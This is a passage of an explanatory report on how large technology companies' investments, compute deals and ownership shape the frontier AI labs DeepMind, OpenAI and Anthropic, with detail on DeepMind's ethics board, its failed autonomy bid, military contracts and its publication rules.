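# How big technology companies' investments shape frontier AI labs: DeepMind and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic and its cloud investors

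## Why AI labs depend on large technology companies

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three depend on a few much larger technology companies. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft has financed OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of Anthropic. These companies also supply the labs with compute (the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models) and sell the labs' models to their own business customers.

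The founders of all three labs talked mainly about research and its benefit to humanity. All three labs now sell products, and much of their work goes into improving them. The investors' money came with conditions, but over the same years models also became far more expensive to build, strong rivals appeared, and the founders had their own ideas about how to pay for the work. A lab with quite different backers might also have turned to selling products.

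### The three labs and their partners

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Of the three labs, DeepMind has the simplest relationship with its backer, because Google is its only owner and funds it through an internal budget instead of the kind of contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have. Its main product is Gemini, a family of models that Google uses in its search engine and sells access to through its cloud business.

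OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Its founders said they would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, the year the partnership began according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit company after a reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI has raised more money since, so the share is probably smaller now. When the two companies loosened their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave no percentage and described Microsoft as "a major shareholder" and its primary cloud partner.

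Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 (Caproasia, 2026). Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Google had invested $550 million in Anthropic by October 2023, when it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Those figures come from press reports collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority. Amazon also began investing in 2023, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

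Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. On that day Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to a report on the final prospectus (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies (Anthropic 2026). Microsoft therefore owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google owns part of Anthropic and all of DeepMind, a direct competitor.

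| | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2010, as a research company | 2015, as a nonprofit | 2021, by former OpenAI staff |
| Main partners | Google | Microsoft | Amazon and Google |
| First deal | Purchase in 2014 | $1 billion in 2019 | Investments by both in 2023 |
| Present tie | Wholly owned | Part-owned: Microsoft had roughly 27% in October 2025 | Several investors: Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% in November 2026 |
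| Who chooses the board or management | Google | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Independent trustees choose most directors; the founders have the largest say over the rest |
| Source of compute | Google's own data centres | Microsoft first, others allowed | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |

### What the labs need and what the partners get

A lab has to pay for a model long before the model earns anything. In an April 2024 interview cited by FTC staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from company accounts that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

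Borrowing on that scale is hard for a young company with few assets, so labs have mostly raised money by selling equity, or shares of ownership in the company. The lab never has to repay the money, and the value of the investor's stake rises or falls with the value of the lab.

Anthropic's revenue in that same quarter was $11.6 billion, about twice its compute bill, but it still depends on large technology companies, partly because its future bills are much larger. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had promised roughly $800 billion to suppliers of compute. Building a data centre also takes more than money. Someone has to find the land and power, connect thousands of specialised chips so that they can work together on one model, and remove the heat. Few companies can do this at the scale a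 frontier lab needs.

The companies that can supply frontier labs with enough compute are mostly cloud providers, which rent it out over the internet. The largest are Amazon (through AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). In 2023 some AI developers were waiting months for servers with the right chips, according to press reports that the FTC staff cite. The staff also quote an unnamed cloud partner as saying that the quality of AI results had come to depend mostly on how much compute was available for training. If that is right, a lab that has to wait longer for compute falls behind, however talented its researchers are.

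Cloud providers have usually asked labs for a compute commitment in return for their investments. This is a contractual promise to buy a minimum amount of compute over a set period. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. In the deals that the FTC staff examined, the labs had to spend a large portion of the partner's investment on the partner's own cloud. The staff call this "circular spending" and suggest that it may be one way for a cloud provider to limit its potential losses. An investor that gets much of its money back as sales risks less than the size of its investment suggests.

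Labs also need customers, and the cloud providers already have them. A bank that runs its systems on AWS can add Anthropic's Claude models to the same bill without vetting a new supplier. Sales through these cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud provider keeps a fee on each sale. In a related arrangement, called a revenue share, OpenAI pays Microsoft a fixed percentage of its sales. These payments run through 2030, up to a total cap, under the terms OpenAI published in April 2026.

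The most visible benefit for the partners is cloud revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it made from Xbox. This revenue also gives OpenAI some leverage over Microsoft, since few companies can risk offending a customer of that size.

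Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and at the offering price its stake was worth about $161 billion. Google had invested about $33 billion, and its stake was worth $147 billion. Lichtenberg puts the combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Both companies can keep that gain without changing anything at Anthropic, as long as the share price holds up. Like every other shareholder, they therefore have an interest in Anthropic's sales.

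Partners also get models for their own products. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it can build them into its software. A stake in a lab also protects the partner if its own models disappoint. One cloud provider wrote in an internal document, which the FTC staff quote with the lab's name blacked out, that if it waited for its own models to mature, "we risk not participating" in developing the necessary technology, whereas a partnership would let it learn how to develop it sooner. This is good evidence that at least one partner wanted knowledge as much as profit. A partner with that motive has more reason to care about access to the lab's research than about which products the lab launches.

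### Four routes of influence

An investor can affect a lab's decisions through votes, contract terms, or control of something the lab cannot operate without. It can also affect them without doing anything, if the lab's managers act on their guesses about what investors will reward.

Formal votes are the easiest form of investor influence to check, because company documents set them out. Google owns DeepMind and can direct it without a vote. At Anthropic, Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, and a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic says its directors must also consider the interests of people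 whom its conduct materially affects. This duty gives directors a lawful reason to refuse an investor but does not specify when they should, and a board that always favoured growth could probably defend each decision.

An investor without voting rights can still write conditions into a contract. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Such targets give a lab a reason to work on things it can sell, but they change its behaviour only if it would otherwise have missed them, so they may have no effect on a lab whose sales are already growing quickly. The FTC staff found other terms that give partners influence over labs, including rights to be consulted and promises of exclusive or preferential treatment, though not every deal had all of them.

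A partner that supplies a lab's compute can influence the lab without any right to give it orders. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own need for compute first, or that of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", as Lichtenberg quotes it. This part of a prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic depends on its partners, but not that any of them has exploited this. The dependence matters more when a lab can't easily leave. Moving a model from one type of chip to another can take a long time, according to FTC staff. Anthropic has spent years on software that spreads its work across several makers' chips, has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, and has begun to lease its own data centres, according to Forlini. OpenAI is now allowed to buy from Microsoft's competitors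 too, but DeepMind has no comparable way to reduce its dependence on Google.

Investors' influence is hardest to document when managers act in anticipation of it. A manager who expects investors to dislike a slow research project may cancel it before anybody complains, and no contract or email will record the reason. Mowshowitz sees something similar in Anthropic's S-1. In his reading, the company mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. This is one commentator's judgement of a document that lawyers write largely to a formula. An S-1 is also written for people who might buy shares on the stock market, and Amazon and Google already knew the company well. If Anthropic did soften its language, it may have done so for new investors such as pension funds rather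 than for Amazon and Google.

### When a change counts as an investor's doing

A lab's shift toward products can be attributed to an investor only if competition, costs and the founders' own plans do not explain it equally well. If they do, the investor's influence is unproven but still possible.

The order of events does not show whether an investment caused a lab's later actions. If a lab takes a large investment and launches a product a year later, the investor may have pushed for the product. Or the lab may have already decided to compete at the frontier, and that decision led to both the investment and the product. According to an FTC staff report, one of the companies studied believed that only a few players could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way for labs to stay ahead. On that account, labs formed the partnerships because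 they were already competing at the frontier.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested that July, so Microsoft could hardly have ordered the change as a shareholder. OpenAI's leaders said at the time that they needed billions of dollars for compute and could not raise that much as a nonprofit. They surely designed the new company to suit investors like Microsoft, but any large investor would have wanted a claim on future profits. The change therefore resulted from the cost of compute and what investors generally expect, rather than from Microsoft's particular influence.

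Costs are hard to treat as a separate explanation, because the investors helped make them possible. Anthropic could not have reached a quarterly compute bill of $5.6 billion if nobody had financed the earlier, smaller ones, and a lab with such a bill has to sell something. The useful comparison is therefore with the same lab funded by somebody else. That comparison is realistic in 2026, because Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering, more than three times what Google, Microsoft and the chip companies paid for their shares in the sale alongside it. In 2019 or 2023, a lab would have had far fewer other sources of funding, and a partner may have had more influence over it.

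Some evidence can distinguish a partner's influence from the effects of competition and costs. A contract clause or an internal message may show a partner asking for a particular change. Labs with different investors may behave differently under the same competitive pressure. The strongest evidence is when a lab does something that loses it sales and benefits its partner. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long kept its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, exclusive to Azure. OpenAI gained the right to serve all its products through any cloud provider only in April 2026. A lab in need of revenue would want to sell through every cloud, as Anthropic does, so neither competition nor costs can explain the restriction. The contract with Microsoft explains where OpenAI sold its models, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI started selling them.

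## Google's promises to DeepMind and the failed bid for autonomy

As DeepMind's sole owner, Google faced only the limits it had accepted when it bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's founders negotiated several limits, then spent years trying to make them legally binding.

### The terms of the sale

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but did not disclose the price. An AFP story, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cites reports of $400 million to $500 million, while Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* gives $600 million. DeepMind's website was a single page, and Google was paying for a group of researchers and whatever they might discover.

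DeepMind's founders could have kept the company independent, according to 9to5Google, but Google offered compute and a steady supply of cash. Hassabis has explained the sale by saying that a founder who doesn't have to keep raising money can spend that time on research. Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind, which put the founders in a good position to ask for conditions.

DeepMind asked Google for a ban on military use of DeepMind's AI and for oversight by an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership, according to Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Hassabis, in the interview *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*, revealed that the two companies had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary, the contract barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's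 intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

These terms were weak because Google controlled both parties to them once the sale closed. A sole shareholder can replace a company's directors, so DeepMind could hardly have taken its parent to court. The accounts DeepMind (2024) filed for 2023 list only two directors of its main UK company, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, and neither is a founder. Large groups often fill such posts with lawyers and finance staff, and Hassabis ran the lab without being a director. Still, only an outside body with its own rights could have held Google to the agreement, and the ethics board was the only such body in the deal.

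### The ethics board

The public learned of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about it several times over the next three years, but DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. Even so, senior staff cited the board as proof that the company was trying to lead on ethics.

Parmy Olson, a journalist who has covered DeepMind for years, reports in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and that Google then let it lapse. Google had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Musk co-founded OpenAI as a rival that December. Outsiders who know enough about AI to oversee a lab will often have interests in other labs. But Google had years to look for members without such conflicts.

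According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's staff learned in 2021 that a body made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work in place of the independent ethics board. The founders had wanted outsiders to act as a check on Google. Google's wish to keep decisions about its own subsidiary in-house explains this outcome better than competition and costs do, because an independent ethics board costs very little.

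### Patient records and the review panel

DeepMind made separate promises to the public when it began working with British hospitals. Its main health product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test the app. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law by doing so.

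To reassure patients, DeepMind promised never to link their records to Google accounts, products or services, and it appointed a panel of independent reviewers who could examine its health work and publish their findings. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google, which was setting up its own health division, and that the panel would close. The transfer took effect in 2019.

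Critics such as the legal scholar Julia Powles called this a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and that nobody would combine them with Google's data. That reply is fair with regard to the records, because moving a team to Google is different from merging databases. Closing the panel is harder to defend, because patients lost their outside reviewers when Google took direct charge of the product, which was when they had the most reason to want them. Google may well have had an ordinary business reason for the move, since a small research lab is not well suited to selling hospital software around the world, but it could have moved the team without closing the panel.

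### The structures DeepMind proposed

While these promises were failing, DeepMind's leaders were negotiating with Google for more autonomy. The talks began around 2015, when Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet. They continued until Google called them off in April 2021, as Olson reported in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

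DeepMind's leaders proposed several options, including, according to Singh, a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure. Business Insider reported in 2021 that the nonprofit-style option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders. Alphabet would have kept funding the lab in return for an exclusive licence to its technology, provided Alphabet did not use it for weapons or surveillance. Mallaby describes a secret campaign by Hassabis between 2016 and 2019, called Project Mario, to make Google accept an independent safety board.

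| Proposal | What it would have changed | What Google would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate company within Alphabet | Managers would answer to Alphabet, not to Google's product divisions | Full ownership, through Alphabet |
| Partial spin-out | Other owners would have a say in choosing the board | A stake in the lab |
| Company limited by guarantee | No shareholder could direct the lab or sell it | A licence to the technology, in return for funding |
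| Independent safety board | Outsiders would decide some questions of safety and ethics | Ownership and day-to-day control |

The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. A separate company within Alphabet would not have addressed that concern, because Alphabet's management could have reversed the arrangement at any time. The company limited by guarantee would have addressed it best. It would also have put DeepMind in roughly the position that OpenAI later had with Microsoft, with its own board but a single large funder that could still apply pressure by threatening not to renew its funding.

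Google's reasons for refusing are less well documented than the refusal. The Journal article presents it as part of a wider effort by large technology companies to tighten control over AI research. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* points to money, since Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a commercial return on its research. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that Google was hostile to safety. Under the nonprofit-style structure, Google would have funded years of unprofitable work and then given up its claim as owner just as the work was becoming valuable, which almost any owner would have refused to do. An independent safety board would have required Google to give up much less, so its refusal of one is better evidence that it wanted control for its own sake.

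### Who paid DeepMind

DeepMind had little leverage in these talks because Google was its owner, its lender and practically its only customer. DeepMind's turnover was £265.5 million in 2019 and £826.2 million in 2020, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and nearly all of it came from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts for that year, and a Google company forgave it £1.1 billion in loans.

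A source quoted by ITPro said that DeepMind's income depended on what Alphabet chose to pay for internal services, and that this could be "entirely arbitrary". Its profit in 2020 therefore does not mean that it had found a market. "Entirely arbitrary" goes a little too far, because British tax rules generally require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But research that nobody else buys has no market price, so the group has a good deal of freedom in setting one. DeepMind's turnover of £1.33 billion and profit of £174 million in 2024, reported in an encyclopedia entry on *Google DeepMind*, also reflect how much work Google ordered and what it agreed to pay.

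DeepMind also changed how it described itself in its accounts. For 2022, its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) described a company that specialised in "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning". For 2024, DeepMind described its speciality as developing AI systems by providing research and development services to other companies in the group. Accountants may have preferred the newer wording for tax reasons, and DeepMind's money had come from the group all along, but the wording accurately describes DeepMind's legal position after the talks failed.

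### Freedom to do research

DeepMind's research record up to 2022 suggests that it had some independence, since it worked largely on problems with no obvious customer. Its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Its AlphaFold system predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem that had occupied scientists for almost 50 years, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. DeepMind later made its protein predictions free to use, and the work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

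Google received few products in return. Analytics India Magazine lists WaveNet, which generates speech, and some features for Android phones. Few outside investors would have covered losses of nearly half a billion pounds a year for so few products. Venture capital funds usually want their money back within about ten years, so an independent DeepMind would probably have had to sell something sooner.

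Google gained from this patience. AlphaGo brought it publicity it could not have bought, and a lab known for publishing in *Nature* attracts researchers who might otherwise join a competitor. For most of this period Google and DeepMind seem to have wanted the same thing, so DeepMind's freedom does not prove that it could have defied Google. A better test came when their interests diverged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. A few months later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Gemini became the combined lab's main work.

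Competition explains the timing of that change better than ownership does, because Google had owned DeepMind for almost nine years without making it a product group. An independent DeepMind would have felt some of the same pressure, but it would have had no search business to protect, and its own board, rather than Google, would have decided whether to stay focused on science.

Hassabis and Google both say that the arrangement served DeepMind's mission, because Google's money and compute made the research possible and its products now carry the results to the public. Hassabis has likened Google DeepMind to "the engine room of Google", and DeepMind's 2024 accounts give its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives. AlphaFold strongly supports their claim about the value of Google's funding. Their case is weaker on oversight, because Hassabis's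 three-year campaign for an independent board suggests he did not think Google's goodwill was enough.

Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that he became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, in a reorganisation that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said would speed up the company's AI work. Google did not replace Hassabis as chief executive of DeepMind. The lab's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now runs daily operations from California and reports to Pichai.

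*Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the management change moved power from London to Google's headquarters. Google denied this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis told staff he wanted time to focus on the big picture. The lab had also missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and lost well-known researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most companies would have changed the management of a struggling division, whatever they thought of its independence.

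### Weapons and the staff protests

The ban on military use lasted longest, partly because Google adopted a similar rule for the whole company. In 2018, after staff protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind as the world changed, or he may have been defending his employer's decision. Either way, DeepMind's staff could no longer count on him to defend the original ban he had negotiated.

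In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified systems for any purpose the law allows. According to Nolan, senior DeepMind researchers were among the more than 580 employees who signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after months of internal lobbying. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies, and that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

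Staff also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to Israel since 2021. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract gives Israel's military and weapons makers advanced AI tools. If the contract bars Google from denying service to any one agency, it limited Google's ability to enforce its pledge four years before Google dropped the pledge.

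Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's article, had worked at DeepMind on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She resigned in October 2026 over the American and Israeli contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to. The protesters have won one concession, though not on the contracts. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former employees.

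Ownership alone does not explain the Pentagon deal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, OpenAI with a nonprofit in control of its board, so an independent DeepMind might have signed too. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Google owns a large part of Anthropic but has no votes, so it could not decide for the company whether to keep those restrictions. Google did make the decision for DeepMind, and the lab could not have refused even if most of its researchers had wanted to.

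Some of them now want a formal way to refuse. DeepMind staff in London began a union drive in May 2026, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number at 1,200 and expected a vote soon. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

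The organisers want Google to leave the military contracts and give staff the right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Winning a ballot would not secure either demand. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could accept the result and still refuse to discuss what its AI is used for.

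## The merger of Google's two AI labs and the new rules on research

Until April 2023 Google had two large AI labs, and both published most of what they discovered. Google then merged them to build a single family of models, Gemini, and the combined lab began to hold back some of its papers. Google's ownership may not explain the change, because OpenAI, which no large company owns, had already started to keep its methods secret.

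### Brain, DeepMind and the merger

Google Brain began as a project inside Google and was part of Google Research, a larger division in California. In 2017 researchers there published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. Brain also created TensorFlow, a free software library for building AI models. Brain's staff worked close to Google's products, and within a few years Google was using transformers to improve its search results.

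DeepMind kept more distance. People at Google typically saw it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products, according to Fortune (2023). But both labs had come to train large language models, and The Next Web describes an internal rivalry between them. Google could afford that rivalry while experiments were cheap, but it became harder to justify once each lab needed thousands of chips to train its own version of much the same model.

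ChatGPT made the duplication look worse, because OpenAI had used Google's own invention to build a product that threatened Google's search business. On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced in *Google DeepMind* that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit. He told staff that a single team backed by Google's compute would make much faster progress. Hassabis would run the unit, and its research would feed into Google's future products. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. His first task was a series of powerful models, later named Gemini, that could handle text, images and other media.

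In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they would need to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He added a vice president of product to his leadership team and announced a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. The board's members would come from inside Google, so it could not serve as the independent board he had spent years trying to get.

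Google could respond by merging the labs only because it owned both. An independent DeepMind could have refused. Although the merger was partly a defeat for DeepMind, it also put Hassabis in charge of both groups, including Brain's experts on language models, and gave him a stronger claim on Google's chips.

### How the lab acquired products

At first the new unit built models and other parts of Google turned them into products. That division of labour lasted about 18 months.

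In April 2024 Google moved its remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would put the most compute-intensive work in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of access to it. Google Research kept subjects such as quantum computing, algorithms and applied science. The change made sense as management, but it also put the largest computing budget for AI research under the people responsible for Gemini.

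Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees in June 2024, and the merger had reportedly left some staff frustrated, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

The team behind the Gemini app, Google's answer to ChatGPT, joined Google DeepMind in October 2024. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to get new models into the app sooner and make post-training more efficient. In post-training, developers refine a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of data, and complaints from real users are valuable for this work. Neowin reported that in January 2025 the lab also took over AI Studio and the Gemini API, through which outside programmers use the models. Google DeepMind was now responsible for products used by consumers and paying developers. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950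 million monthly users.

In 2025 Pichai also gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's technology chief, the extra title of chief AI architect. His new job was to get models into Google's products faster, and he reported directly to Pichai in that role, according to Telecomlive's *Google appoints chief AI architect*. When Hassabis gave up his post in August 2026, Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the app and the developer teams, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees from Pichai and Hassabis.

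That handover may have changed less than it seemed. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report by the news site Semafor that Hassabis had stepped back about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling. If these accounts are right, the 2026 reorganisation is weaker evidence of Google tightening its control than some of DeepMind's engineers believed.

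The allocation of chips is better evidence. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and divides them years in advance among research teams, its own products and cloud customers. CNBC reported that many DeepMind researchers are frustrated that they can't get enough TPUs. Meanwhile, Google Cloud sells the same chips to Anthropic. A lab that controlled its own chips would be unlikely to supply a direct competitor while its own researchers were short. Google earns money from the sale and owns part of Anthropic, but much of the resulting shortage falls on DeepMind. Still, an independent DeepMind would have had to rent its chips and might have had fewer.

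Google's search business may also have affected what the lab worked on. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed DeepMind engineer says that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile improving their models' coding, and by August 2026 Google's models trailed well behind on coding tests. A lab without a search business to protect might have noticed the importance of coding sooner. But this is one engineer's account, given with hindsight. Gemini 3 had beaten all its rivals in late 2025, so the strategy can't have looked foolish at the time.

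### What researchers may publish

By 2023, Google's researchers had good reason to regret some of their openness. Their transformer paper was public, and OpenAI had made better commercial use of it than Google had.

The first restrictions came before the merger and applied to Brain. The Washington Post, citing two people who knew about the meeting, reported in May 2023 that Dean had told his staff at a February meeting that they would now share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Dean was then head of Google Research, so the instruction did not cover DeepMind, which was still a separate lab.

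The fullest account of DeepMind's own rules came from the Financial Times on 1 April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a stricter review process and more bureaucracy. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report: researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and some papers had to wait six months. The delay applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically sensitive.

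ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

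*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In that reply, DeepMind didn't dispute the delay or the extra approvals. The scientists spoke anonymously and some had left the company, perhaps unhappily, but there seems little doubt that the rules exist. It is much less clear how often DeepMind has used them to stop a paper.

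The six-month delay looks like an ordinary way to protect a technique from competitors. Suppressing a poor test result protects a product's reputation instead, since a competitor cannot build a better model from knowing that Gemini scored badly. It hurts customers and other researchers who want to know how good the model is. DeepMind had little need to protect a product's reputation before it had a product, but any company that sells models has the same motive, whoever owns it.

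In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and Google's other researchers, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. A matching count for the combined lab would help to show how much the rules reduced DeepMind's output, but there seems to be none. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because the merger put Brain's authors under DeepMind's name and a delayed paper still appears in the total a few months later. It also wouldn't show whether the lab was keeping back its most useful papers.

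DeepMind also tries to stop departing staff from taking their knowledge to competitors. Some senior researchers who resign must spend up to a year on paid leave before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. The terms especially affect people who worked on Gemini. California law makes such agreements largely unenforceable, so they are easier to use in London than at Google's headquarters.

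The publication rules may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the major AI labs' research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave Nolan. Zeki's researchers suspect that the rules contributed. However, of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies publish little about how they build their best models, so few of these people can have moved there for openness. Current and former staff mentioned higher pay, poor morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public.

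### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's protein-structure system, AlphaFold, allows a closer comparison, because the same lab released two versions of it three years apart on very different terms.

DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, along with the scientific paper. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute on a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted protein structures. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used the system, according to Sherwood News. Later in 2021, Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs, with Hassabis as its chief executive.

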